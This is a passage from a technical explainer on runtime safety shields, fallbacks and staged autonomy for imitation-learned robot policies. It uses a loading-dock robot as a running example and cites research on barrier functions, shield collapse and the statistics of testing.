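- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, which sets how fast the margin may shrink.

When the margin is large, the right-hand side is very negative and the system may approach the boundary quickly. As the margin shrinks, so does the permitted rate of approach. On the boundary, the right-hand side is zero and the margin is not allowed to shrink at all. Some earlier versions required that the margin never shrink, even far from the boundary, which would have stopped the dock robot from moving towards the edge.

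For the dock robot, let d be the distance to the edge, v the speed towards it and u the acceleration towards it. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/4, so a natural margin is h = d − v²/4. The margin's rate of change is −v − vu/2. The first term comes from the robot's movement towards the edge, and the second from the change in its stopping distance. If α(h) is h per second, the condition at 1 m/s becomes u ≤ 2(h − 1).

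| Distance from the edge | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration towards the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 m | 3 m | 4 m/s² (no practical limit) |
| 1.25 m | 1 m | 0 (may keep its speed) |
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 0.25 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

At each decision, the shield solves a small optimisation problem to find the acceptable action closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy proposes holding speed 0.75 m from the edge, the shield applies half braking. The engineer can make the shield intervene later by choosing a steeper α. With α(h) = 5h, the robot may keep its speed until it is 0.45 m from the edge. The inequality has to hold continuously, so a robot that decides every 0.1 s needs some extra distance.

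In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) apply the method to adaptive cruise control, where the driver's chosen speed can conflict with a safe distance from the car ahead. Their controller gives up the chosen speed when it can't satisfy both. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) use a barrier function on a robot that follows spoken or written instructions, and warn that the barrier function's corrections can push the policy into states it wasn't trained for.

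The 2019 paper also proves that satisfying the inequality brings the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it over the boundary. This wouldn't help the dock robot with the margin defined above. A negative h means that full braking can no longer stop the robot in time, so none of its actions can satisfy the inequality. The engineer can fix this by calculating h for braking at 1 m/s² when the robot can brake at 2 m/s². The robot can then still brake harder than h assumes when it crosses the boundary.

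### Choosing a form

| Form | What the engineer needs | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from a formal model | Written rules and a model with few states | Rules about sequences, such as valves and door locks |
| Simplex with a region computed in advance | A trusted controller and a proven region | Simple motion and a small onboard computer |
| Model predictive shielding | A simulation that runs at every decision | Moving obstacles and many variables |
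| Control barrier function | A formula for h and its rate of change | Tasks where sudden switches do harm |

Hobbs and colleagues recommend computing the safe region in advance for simple systems and relying more on run-time simulation as systems become more complex. When conditions change, an engineer can update a simulation but has to recompute a safe region that was computed in advance. However, longer simulations are more sensitive to small errors in the model.

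The stopping-distance formula is enough for the dock's edge, which doesn't move. Model predictive shielding would be better for moving hazards such as workers and lorries. These kinds of shield also work well together, since a simulation only has to run until the robot reaches a region already proved safe.

### The wet floor

The dock's shield assumes the robot can brake at 2 m/s², so it permits 1 m/s at 0.35 m from the edge. If rain halves the braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.10 m for the action and 0.50 m to stop, or 0.60 m in total, so it goes over the edge at about 0.7 m/s with the brake fully on. Even this braking is better than on the very slippery surface used for the earlier map.

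The shield fails on nearly every dangerous approach in these conditions. A robot that heads straight for the edge at a steady speed of 0.4 m/s or more will fall, because the shield always brakes too late. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a dry floor.

The formal shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have a similar weakness. Their algorithm counts any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the controller, so the shield is not designed to handle anything the engineer left out of the model, such as a wet floor. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) finds that, under disturbances, a barrier function can keep the system inside a somewhat larger region than intended. The engineer can allow for this by moving the boundary inward, but only after estimating how large the disturbances will be.

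The simplest remedy is to assume the weakest braking ever possible on the dock. With a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the robot may travel at 1 m/s only if it is at least 1.10 m from the edge. It can go closer if it slows down, to 0.54 m/s at 0.35 m, for example. Alternatively, the robot could test its brakes in the middle of the dock at the start of each trip, which takes half a second on a dry floor, but this test would miss a puddle further along.

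### Sensors and the definition of harm

A shield with a perfect model of braking can still fail if its measurements are wrong. If the robot overestimates its distance from the edge by 10 cm, the shield will brake 10 cm too late. Adding 10 cm to the required distance fixes this, but adding distance around a worker doesn't help if the camera fails to detect the worker.

The fallback relies on sensors too. Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft towards what its instruments indicate is up, so with a faulty navigation system it could roll upside down and pull into the ground. Its designers therefore made it monitor its supporting systems and kept it from acting when one had failed. The dock robot can follow a safer rule, because it can stay still if its distance sensor has failed before it starts moving.

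Third, a shield depends on how harm is defined, since it enforces only the rules it is given. A shield whose rules cover only the edge will let the robot drive into a worker at full speed. A shield may also cause harm itself, for example if hard braking throws an unsecured crate at someone in front. The designers of Auto GCAS, a system that exists to prevent collisions, ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". This order forced them to ask what harm the automatic manoeuvre could cause.

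### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Stopping is a good fallback for a slow robot on a flat dock. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that stopping prevents a collision only if there is enough distance left to brake. Even then, a stationary car on a motorway can cause a crash, so designers of automated cars often prefer to have the car leave the traffic before it stops.

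That preference led to a serious injury in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to the suspension order that California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued on 24 October 2023, the Cruise car braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, and travelled about 6 m at up to 11 km/h before stopping again.

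Cruise told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in a November 2023 recall report that its collision detection software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and the new software makes the car stay where it is after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

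The Cruise car was already stationary, and staying there would have been the right fallback. Pulling over needed its own check, like any other action, including whether anyone was under the car. At the rate Cruise estimated, ordinary test driving was unlikely to reveal the problem. To find it, an engineer would have to list the situations in which the fallback could start and work out what it would do in each.

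In surgery, a robot can stop safely after some steps but not others. Surgeons clip the cystic duct before they cut it, so a robot that stops after placing the clips leaves the patient stable. If it cut first, it couldn't safely stop until it had closed the duct. Designers can also order the steps of other tasks to keep a safe stop available for as long as possible. If a surgical patient is bleeding, however, the fallback has to be a surgeon who is ready to take over.

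An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a kind of flight it can maintain. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a clear area. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a return to level flight as the fallback for a modified F-16. The system, Guardrails, calculates how close the aircraft is to the last state from which that manoeuvre would still work. The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from any limit, and as the margin shrinks, Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with the manoeuvre.

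Five test flights covered 14 scenarios, with limits on altitude, location and acceleration. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 19%. The stronger argument for the system is therefore its mathematics, which requires an accurate model of the aircraft.

Some designs try several fallbacks in turn. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes layered backups as a way to make Simplex less cautious, since one controller may recover where another can't. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) have the robot stop first, then reverse to the last state that offered a safe action, then search for a new plan, and finally call a person. This order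 suits a warehouse robot but not an aircraft. They also recommend reporting how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot can achieve an excellent safety record by stopping constantly.

### Teaching a robot to hold still

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which are cloned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make such a policy abandon a forbidden task halfway through. Some policies trained by other methods not to turn on a stove refused when they started from the usual position, but turned it on every time when they took over from the original policy midway through the task. In another task, some policies left the forbidden action unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

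Before using their method, SAFI, the researchers test the fallback by running a simple script that holds the arm still from various points in the task. They use SAFI only if holding still prevents the forbidden result without an accident. They then take the demonstrations of that task and replace every recorded action with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is. They train the policy on these together with ordinary demonstrations of the permitted tasks.

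In simulation, the original policy completed the forbidden task in 99.7% of attempts after a takeover, and the SAFI policy in 1.3%. Accidents such as drops occurred in 12.1% of attempts with the original policy and in none with the SAFI policy. The SAFI policy succeeded at 96.9% and 93.1% of permitted tasks in two test sets, compared with 99.2% and 94.2% for the original. When SAFI training left out the permitted tasks, the policy could no longer do any of them.

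There were no accidents partly because the initial check had excluded tasks where holding still would cause one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unstable object, or contact that has already begun, may require a controlled movement instead. The results also come from only one training run per policy. A designer who already has a separate shield could have it run the holding script directly. SAFI is more useful if the policy itself must recognise a forbidden task, but its response is then learned and could fail in unfamiliar states.

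### Returning to a safe waypoint

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the robot move back instead of holding still. A neural network uses the last three camera frames, the robot's joint state and the policy's proposed action to estimate the chance of a hazard in the near future and the time remaining before it. It does this separately for hazards to the robot, such as collisions or getting stuck, and hazards to objects, such as drops. About once a second, a second network chooses whether to continue, save the current position as a waypoint, or return to an earlier waypoint. After a return, the policy tries again and may take a different path because its actions are partly random.

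The experiments covered 24 simulated tasks, each run 16 times. With one widely used policy, OpenVLA-OFT, the share of runs with a hazard to the robot fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success hardly changed (67.7% before and 68.2% after). On three real tasks, including stacking cups and folding cloth, hazards fell by about 78% over 25 runs of each task.

Moving back was important to SafeLoop's result. In tests with another policy, hazards to the robot occurred in 20.8% of runs without protection, 16.6% when the system only drew a new action from the same position, and 5.2% with SafeLoop. A version that simply stopped at each predicted hazard almost never finished a task.

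These are large improvements for a robot that handles cups, but about one run in 18 (5.7%) still involves a hazard. SafeLoop also doesn't follow the central rule. It treats a waypoint as "safe" if the network rates it as low-risk, and it looks for a collision-free path back only when it tries to return. If it finds none, it cancels the return. A shield that followed the rule would have refused the action that made the return impossible.

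On the dock, a robot that decides once a second travels 1 m between decisions, so it would need 1.25 m rather than 0.35 m to stop on a dry floor. Lou and colleagues also note that returning the arm to an earlier position doesn't undo irreversible changes to the scene. If the robot has already dropped a crate on someone, driving back to the last waypoint doesn't undo the injury.

### Learned shields for harms that are hard to specify

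An engineer can write down the position of the dock's edge, but it is much harder to write a formula for spilling the contents of a bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduces a shield that learns such harms from camera images. A world model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, z, and predicts how z will change with each action. A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled as failures or not, gives a score l(z), which is negative for a failure. A further network then learns the value

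V(z) = min{ l(z), max V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all possible actions. Ahmed and Begum's map of recoverable states uses a similar formula, but follows what their policy would do. Here V assumes the best available action at every step, so a negative value means that the robot will spill the bag whatever it does, at least according to the world model.

In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the engineer sets a threshold δ of zero or more for the shield. If the policy's action would take V below δ, the robot instead takes the action with the highest value. The system learns both V and this safest action by practising inside the world model, so nobody has to demonstrate recoveries or spill a real bag for each attempt. The classifier still needs some examples of failure, so the method suits harms that are easy to stage and clean up, such as a spilled bag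 of sweets that takes a few minutes to sweep up.

The definition of harm can change while the robot is in use. *AnySafe* (2025) trains the shield on many images, each showing an outcome to avoid, and lets the user supply a new image later. For example, a dock worker could show the robot a photograph of a toppled crate. The shield would then have to classify which other scenes are similar to the photograph, and the worker should test those classifications before relying on them.

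The main weakness is the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can predict plausible but false futures in unfamiliar situations. The shield then overestimates safety and can miss even the kinds of failure in its training data. This is the wet-floor problem again, but it is harder to find because the engineer can't look up the assumed braking rate in a neural network.

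Zhong and colleagues limit the effect of such errors by using the learned predictions only to choose among actions that a conventional shield has already approved. In 600 simulated attempts, adding the predictions raised task success by 7 percentage points over the conventional shield alone, and the share of collisions that the predictions missed fell from 21% to 14%. A robot that relied on the predictions alone would still get no warning of those missed collisions. The dock robot could use learned predictions in the same way to avoid spilling its load, while the stopping-distance check keeps it away from the edge.

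## What an override does to a cloned policy

A shield can prevent every accident and still make a cloned policy useless by causing distribution shift. When the shield replaces an action, the robot ends up in a different state from the one the policy's action would have led to, and the expert may never have visited that state.

### From one override to a stalled trip

Suppose the dock robot heads for the edge at 1 m/s and the shield brakes, stopping it within 10 cm of the edge. The driver never stopped there, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and the policy's next proposal is little better than a guess. If it proposes to drive forwards, the shield overrides it again. The robot hasn't moved, so the camera shows the same picture 0.1 s later. If the policy always proposes the same action for the same picture, it will repeat this one ten times a second, and the shield will block it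 every time, until somebody intervenes.

A policy that takes its own speed or last action as an input can also stall in the middle of the dock. It may keep braking after a single override, like the car that learned to stop at a yellow light.

A robot can even stall without entering an unfamiliar state. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, consider controllers that would always reach their goal if left alone, but can stop in the wrong place or loop forever once a barrier function is added. On the dock, this could happen if a pallet stood exactly between the robot and its destination. The policy outputs only forward movement, the shield cancels it, and nothing moves the robot sideways. Tuning the controller and the shield together removed such resting points in simulated obstacle problems, but the method is for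 linear controllers, not neural networks like the cloned policy.

### Braking along the planned path

One way to reduce the shift is to let the shield change only the robot's speed. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, turn the policy's next few actions into a path and slow or stop the robot along it. They also leave speed out of the policy's inputs, so that stopping doesn't create an unfamiliar situation.

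In simulations of three robot-arm tasks with a ball moving around the table, the unprotected policy completed 91% of attempts on average but was unsafe. A barrier function that pushed the arm off its path reduced success to 4%. A shield that braked the arm along its path resulted in 69% success when it forbade all contact with the ball and 72% when it allowed gentle contact.

This works if the obstacle moves away, but Huang and colleagues point out that it can't get a robot past one that stays put. The dock robot would wait behind a parked pallet indefinitely.

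### InteR-VLA: demonstrating more than one route

Huang and colleagues instead let the shield push the robot off its path, and train the policy on a wider range of routes. They tested their method, InteR-VLA, on a real Franka robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or push a drawer shut. An obstacle blocked the direct route in every run. They used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. For each task, they recorded 50 ordinary demonstrations and added 150 more of one kind:

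- direct routes, like the first 50
- curved or offset routes, with no obstacle in the way
- routes over, to the left and to the right of an obstacle

The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

| Policy and task | Direct routes, no shield | Direct routes, shield | Varied routes, shield | Routes around obstacles, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
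| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 0% to as much as 90%, combines the effects of the shield and the new demonstrations. With the shield on throughout, the new demonstrations raised safe success from 5% or 40% to between 65% and 90%. That is still a large improvement, although the 90% figure comes from 18 successes in 20 runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 72%.

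With π0.5 and without the shield, the robot finished 30% of sponge runs and 45% of drawer runs, but it hit the obstacle in every run. The shield prevented all the collisions and cut completion to 5%, a drop that the 0% figure also does not reflect.

The variety of demonstrations mattered more than their number. With the same number of demonstrations, π0.5 did better on the sponge task as they went from covering one way around the obstacle to two and then three. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined 100 obstacle-avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task with 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations, safe success on the drawer task was 65%, compared with 5% for ordinary demonstrations alone. A designer might therefore be able to demonstrate some detours on a harmless task.

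π0.5 still needed the shield after the new demonstrations. Without it, the policy avoided collisions in 65–80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and only 35–50% with unfamiliar ones.

### FailBank and shield collapse

*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently the same shield can affect similar tasks. In the paper's simulator, a robot arm picks up a named food item and puts it in a bowl without disturbing protected objects. The shield, AEGIS, uses an AI model to find those objects and a barrier function to steer the gripper away from them. The cost in the table measures unwanted contact caused by the policy.

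| Task | Success, policy alone | Success, with shield | Cost, policy alone | Cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | 89.3% | 88.0% | 33.9 | 11.2 |
| Apple | 8.0% | 7.3% | 65.9 | 89.3 |
| Tomato | 74.0% | 28.7% | 53.1 | 21.2 |
| Onion | 81.3% | 1.3% | 0.07 | 0 |

Cui and colleagues distinguish three regimes. The mango task shows effective shielding, with much less contact than without the shield and almost the same success. The apple task shows a policy bottleneck, because the policy rarely succeeds with or without the shield. The tomato task shows what they call shield collapse, in which a capable policy stops finishing its task.

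The drop in success is even worse with the onion, which sits close to the protected bottles. Steering the gripper away from the bottles also steers it away from the onion. In one run, the shield overrode 80 of 300 actions, and the robot ran out of time. The policy had hardly touched the bottles without the shield, so the shield lowered the success rate by 80 percentage points while barely reducing contact.

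More accurate perception didn't solve the problem. When Cui and colleagues gave a similar shield the exact position of every object, success on the onion task fell to zero across 150 runs. On the mango task, success fell to 50.7% and the cost almost tripled.

### Learning from corrections without executing them

FailBank, the method that Cui and colleagues propose, uses the shield's corrections as training data.

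1. The policy acts in the simulator. At each step, the shield calculates a correction, which the system logs but does not execute.
2. The system keeps useful corrections from well before any contact, and gives more weight to those followed by safe progress. It also keeps successful actions that needed no correction.
3. It adds these records to those from earlier rounds.
4. It trains an update to the original policy. It accepts the update only if the error on held-out records rises by no more than 10% and the policy's actions stay close to the original ones.

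Recording the shield's corrections without executing them resembles DAgger with the shield in place of the expert, because the policy's own actions determine which states receive labels. Executing the corrections would change those states. In 46 matched runs of a mango task, executing them turned five failures into successes and eight successes into failures. As a result, 89% of the failure records came from runs that the policy would have completed alone.

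FailBank collected its data on one easy mango task. Across ten tasks, it raised the average success of π0.5 from 66.0% to 74.5% and cut the average cost by 36%, though the change in cost was not statistically significant. The corrections explain only part of the gain in success. On the hard apple task, retraining raised success from 8% to 34%. Retraining on the same records still raised it to 19% without the corrections, and to 20% with the corrections pointed in random directions.

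This method would correct a real robot's policy without accidents on the robot, because the accidents happen beforehand in a simulator. There, the robot arm executes the policy's unsafe actions, including those that hit a bottle. The method therefore depends on a simulator that can restart after a collision and that resembles the real task closely enough. It also depends on exact object positions during training and on a shield whose corrections are worth copying. A shield that has the bottles' positions may still be unable to show the policy how to pick up an onion. Cui and colleagues tested the result only in simulation, and found no clear improvement when the obstacles moved.

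During shadow running, the dock's owner could log the shield's corrections without a simulator or any accidents, but only for the states the driver visits.

FailBank's retrained policy runs without a shield, which would be unacceptable on the dock. When Cui and colleagues restored the shield, AEGIS, success on the onion task fell from 84.7% to 2.7%. Retraining on the corrections had not taught the policy to work with the shield, so engineers need to test every retrained policy with the shield on.

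### Safe dead ends

A shield can also allow an action that causes a stall much later. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) define a safe dead end as an action that passes the local safety check but leaves the policy no chance of finishing the task safely. Whether an action is a safe dead end depends on the policy. A driver might easily finish from the same place, so a safe dead end need not lead to an unrecoverable state.

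In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) criticise conventional barrier functions for checking only present safety, not whether the system can recover later. The dock's shield does check that the robot can still stop safely, but that doesn't guarantee that the policy can then complete the delivery.

Nguyen and colleagues measure what an action leaves possible with a quantity called feasible-future mass. Consider every way the task could continue after action a if the same policy keeps choosing the actions. Discard the continuations that fail or break the safety limit, weight the rest by their reward and cost, and take the average:

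Z(h, a) = E[ S × exp(βR − λC) ].

- h is everything the policy has observed and done so far.
- S is 1 if the task finishes within the safety limit, and 0 otherwise.
- R and C are the reward and cost still to come.
- β and λ set how much reward and cost matter.

If β and λ are zero, Z is the probability that the policy finishes safely after taking action a. The ideal score for a is then Z multiplied by the probability that the policy assigns to a.

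Suppose a pallet blocks the middle of the dock, and the shield allows the robot to pass on either side. The edge side leads into a gap beside a parked lorry, and the robot would have to reverse to get out. The driver never reversed in the recordings, so the policy can't do it.

| Action | Policy's probability | Z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the edge side | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass on the wall side | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

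The policy prefers the edge side, but the score selects the wall side.

This score doesn't always select the safest action. If the policy got through the gap only 30% of the time, the edge side would still score 0.24 and be selected. A designer who cares more about finishing safely than about following the policy's preferences should rank the actions by Z alone. The robot would still need a shield, because Z, like ThriftyDAgger's measure of risk, doesn't distinguish a fall from a harmless stall.

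### Why the first gate misses dead ends

Calculating Z exactly is usually impractical while a robot is running. VICS-G, the method Nguyen and colleagues tested, uses a rough substitute that lowers the score of actions the robot has recently repeated or just tried without success. The policy proposes an action, and a gate checks whether it repeats a move that has just failed or caused a collision, ends the task too early, or breaks an explicit rule. If the gate finds no problem, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the system ranks the proposal together with the policy's 12 most likely actions and can replace it with the highest-ranked one.

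In tests on three kinds of simulated household task, with two versions of the policy for each, VICS-G reduced average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%. Success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. The setting with the largest reduction in safety cost also had the largest drop in success, from 78.0% to 75.5%. A simpler method based only on immediate risk reduced safety cost by 36–88%, but it lowered success by up to 20 points.

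Estimating the future may not have contributed to these results. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that part of the score, they found no statistically clear difference in safety cost in any setting. Much of the benefit may have come from the gate and the other penalties for repeating failed moves.

The gate can also make VICS-G miss a safe dead end. On the dock, the first turn towards the edge side of the pallet doesn't repeat a failed move, cause a collision or break a rule. The gate accepts it, so the system never compares it with a turn towards the wall side. Even a perfect estimate of Z wouldn't help, because the system ranks actions only after the gate has found a problem. By the time the robot is stuck and the gate reacts, the better route may no longer be available.

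Another version, VICS-R, simulates four continuations for each of up to three actions, once near the start of a task, even if the gate has found no problem. The number of tasks finished without any safety cost rose from 48 to 52 out of 172, which could easily be chance. Four continuations are also too few to identify a dead end reliably, because all four would fail about 66% of the time even if the policy had a 10% chance of finishing safely. The dock's engineers could run hundreds of continuations in advance for the few places where the robot has to choose a route.

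### Choosing a remedy from the logs

The logs should record each proposed action, the action that replaced it, the other actions to which the policy gave high probability, the robot's progress, and how closely its situation resembles the recordings.

If the first override of a trip often happens in the same familiar place, with a similar correction each time, the policy has probably learned the wrong action there. Engineers can then retrain it on filtered behaviour. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes how to do this with a fixed set of recordings, by training the policy towards the safe actions the shield would substitute. Such retraining is reasonable if the corrected action still leads towards the goal, which it didn't in the onion task.

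Retraining can also make a policy dependent on its safety filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), agents trained with one method collided in 98.3% of episodes after the researchers removed the filter. With the filter on, a dangerous proposal and its safe replacement have the same result, so training doesn't favor the safe one. Adding a training step in which the agents imitated a filtered controller eliminated the collisions in the original setting.

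If the policy does well until the first override and then proposes one bad action after another in unfamiliar states, demonstrations that cover more states are a better remedy. Engineers can confirm this pattern by starting the policy in a simulator from the positions where the shield left it. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) proposes pushing the expert towards dangerous states during demonstrations, so that the recordings show how to recover. For the dock, the driver should demonstrate these recoveries in the simulator or in the yard with the painted line.

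Reranking is worth trying if the policy's first choice fails the check but its other likely choices pass and lead towards the goal. *EigenSafe* (2025) samples several actions from a cloned policy and favours the safer ones, without retraining the policy. Reranking won't help if every sampled action has the same fault.

Repeated overrides without progress are the sign for a handover to the driver. A long unbroken series is more informative than the total number of overrides. In the failed onion run, the shield overrode 27% of actions, including 49 in a row, but it would also have overridden 18% in a successful run by the retrained policy. An emergency stop from 1 m/s takes the dock robot about five decisions, so a sensible first rule would be to call the driver after ten consecutive overrides without progress. The robot would already be standing still, so the driver could take as long as necessary.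 Recording how the driver gets the robot moving again would also give the policy a demonstration from a state that the shield actually produces, without requiring a robot to fall.

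## Extending the policy's authority in stages

Even with a handover trigger, a shield and a fallback in place, the dock's owner still has to decide when the driver can stop watching. This decision is easier to make for one kind of action at a time than for the whole robot. A thousand clean trips along the middle of the dock are good evidence that the policy can drive there, but almost no evidence that it can drive onto a lorry, where a wheel in the gap would tip the robot over.

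### The order of release

An action counts as unrecoverable here if a mistake could put the robot in an unrecoverable state before anyone can step in. Crossing the gap onto a lorry is therefore unrecoverable, while driving along the middle of the dock is recoverable. The policy gains authority in the following order.

| Stage | Entry test | What sends the policy back | Who decides on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
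| Predict only | The recordings cover the route and the log works | Nothing, since the policy controls nothing | The engineer |
| Take recoverable actions | Few serious disagreements in shadow running, and a brake and stop button that work | Passing the driver's point of no return | The engineer and the driver |
| Propose unrecoverable actions for approval | An agreed number of trips without passing that point | A proposal that would have caused an accident | A safety reviewer, while the driver approves each action |
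| Take them within a shield, with a person watching | Enough correct proposals, and a shield that passes staged tests | A dangerous action that the shield misses | The safety reviewer |
| Act alone | Evidence that the whole system meets the owner's limit on falls | A fall, a failed sensor, a new version of the policy or untested conditions | The owner, on the reviewer's advice |

Promotion should require a person's decision, but demotion should be automatic, as in Weber and Taneja's framework. A needless demotion wastes some of the driver's time, while a mistaken promotion can destroy a robot or crush a worker's foot. The safety reviewer should not be someone whose deadline depends on the answer. At the last stage nobody watches the robot, but there is rarely a good reason to switch off the shield.

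The approval stage provides especially useful evidence because it tests the policy on each unrecoverable action before the robot takes it. At the gap, the robot stops, shows the driver its intended path and waits. With one crossing per trip and five seconds per approval, ten robots making a combined 1,000 trips a day take up about 83 minutes of the driver's time. The engineer can then use the log to see how often the policy would have been wrong, provided the driver notices the bad paths. To check this, the engineer can occasionally show the driver a deliberately bad path that the robot will not execute. If the driver rejects all of 59 such paths, the engineer can be 95% confident that the driver misses fewer than 5% of them in general.

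### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trips, for example, the bound is 1%. The approximation is too high for very small n.

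The trigger that catches 90% of dangerous departures cuts the dock robot's falls from one in 250 trips to one in 2,500. If a shield stops 95% of the remaining falls, and the trigger and shield fail independently, the rate drops to one in 50,000. Confirming that rate directly takes about 150,000 trips without a fall, or 150 days for ten robots making 100 trips a day each.

Even if the robots' true rate were exactly one fall in 50,000 trips, they would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires 150,000 trips without a fall. For an 80% chance, the true rate would have to be about one in 670,000. If they fall once during the test, the owner needs about 237,000 trips in total to support the same claim.

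Before the test begins, the owner should decide how many trips it will include and how to treat any falls. An engineer who restarts the count after every fall will eventually get a clean run by luck. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a clean run, the chance of getting at least one in 14 attempts is about 51%.

The trips also have to be varied enough to count as independent. Even over many trips, a clean record from one dry summer is weak evidence of how the policy will perform in November.

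Sending the policy back to an earlier stage takes much less evidence. If the true rate were one in 50,000, the chance of a fall in the first 1,000 trips would be only 2%, so an owner who sees one that early should doubt the claimed rate before blaming bad luck.

### Two safeguards and one camera

The figure of one fall in 50,000 depends on the trigger and the shield failing independently. Suppose instead that both use the same camera to find the edge, and that low sun sometimes prevents the camera from detecting it. The robots make about 1,000 dangerous departures in 250,000 trips. In the second column below, 40 of these departures happen when the camera misses the edge, so neither safeguard reacts.

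| Out of 1,000 dangerous departures | Independent failures | Shared camera fault |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger misses | 100 | 100 |
| Shield misses | 50 | 50 |
| Both miss | 5 | About 41 |
| Resulting falls | One in 50,000 trips | One in about 6,150 trips |

With the shared fault, adding the shield to the trigger makes the robot only about two and a half times safer, instead of twenty times. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each has the same miss rate in both columns.

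A separate distance sensor for the shield would remove this fault. But if the trigger also stops the robot by braking, a worn brake or a wet floor could still defeat both safeguards. Engineers can look for such problems by listing what each safeguard needs, such as sensors, power, software and brakes, and checking for items on both lists. They can then deliberately cover the camera or weaken the brake in the yard with the painted line and see whether the robot still stops.

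### Ways round the trial count

The most efficient test on the dock is probably to stage the dangerous departures instead of waiting for them. The owner needs the two safeguards together to miss at most 5 in 1,000. Showing this takes about 600 staged departures in which the robot never crosses the painted line, or six afternoons at a hundred per afternoon. Both safeguards run throughout, so the test can reveal faults they share, as long as the engineers reproduce the conditions that cause them, such as low sun.

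Testing the components separately requires even fewer tests. About 29 tests without a failure can show that the trigger misses at most 10% of departures, and 59 can show that the shield misses at most 5%. The owner then has to multiply the two rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

The owner can estimate how often dangerous departures happen in real use by counting near misses, meaning departures that a safeguard caught. Staged tests don't measure this rate. If the robots have 40 near misses in 10,000 trips, the true rate is probably between one in 350 and one in 180. Counting near misses takes far fewer trips than counting falls, but it leaves out cases where the camera doesn't detect the edge and the robot happens to turn away in time, because the log records these as ordinary trips.

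A simulator can run 150,000 trips without damaging anything, but those trips only measure the fall rate in the simulator. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical policies in a learned simulator, counts a run as a failure if an error in the simulated physics directly affects the outcome. This is a sensible precaution against false successes, but it also means a run can fail for reasons unrelated to the policy. Simulators are better for finding failures, which engineers can then reproduce in the yard, than for certifying that a policy has none.

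A formal proof needs no trials for the situations its model covers. It is the only practical option for very low failure rates, since demonstrating a rate as low as one fall in a million trips would take three million trips without a fall. On the dock, the engineers could rely on the proof for the stopping rule and use their trials to test its assumptions about the brakes and the distance sensor.

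### Surgery: the recoverable actions first

Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes autonomous surgery as largely confined to academic research. Camera control is a natural place to start, because a surgeon can correct a bad view by moving the camera. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a system controlled the view throughout complete operations on living tissue. It gave a better view than human assistants and was associated with lower reported workload. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests cloned policies on another of the assistant's tasks, managing the thread while a surgeon stitches.

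### Eight gallbladders

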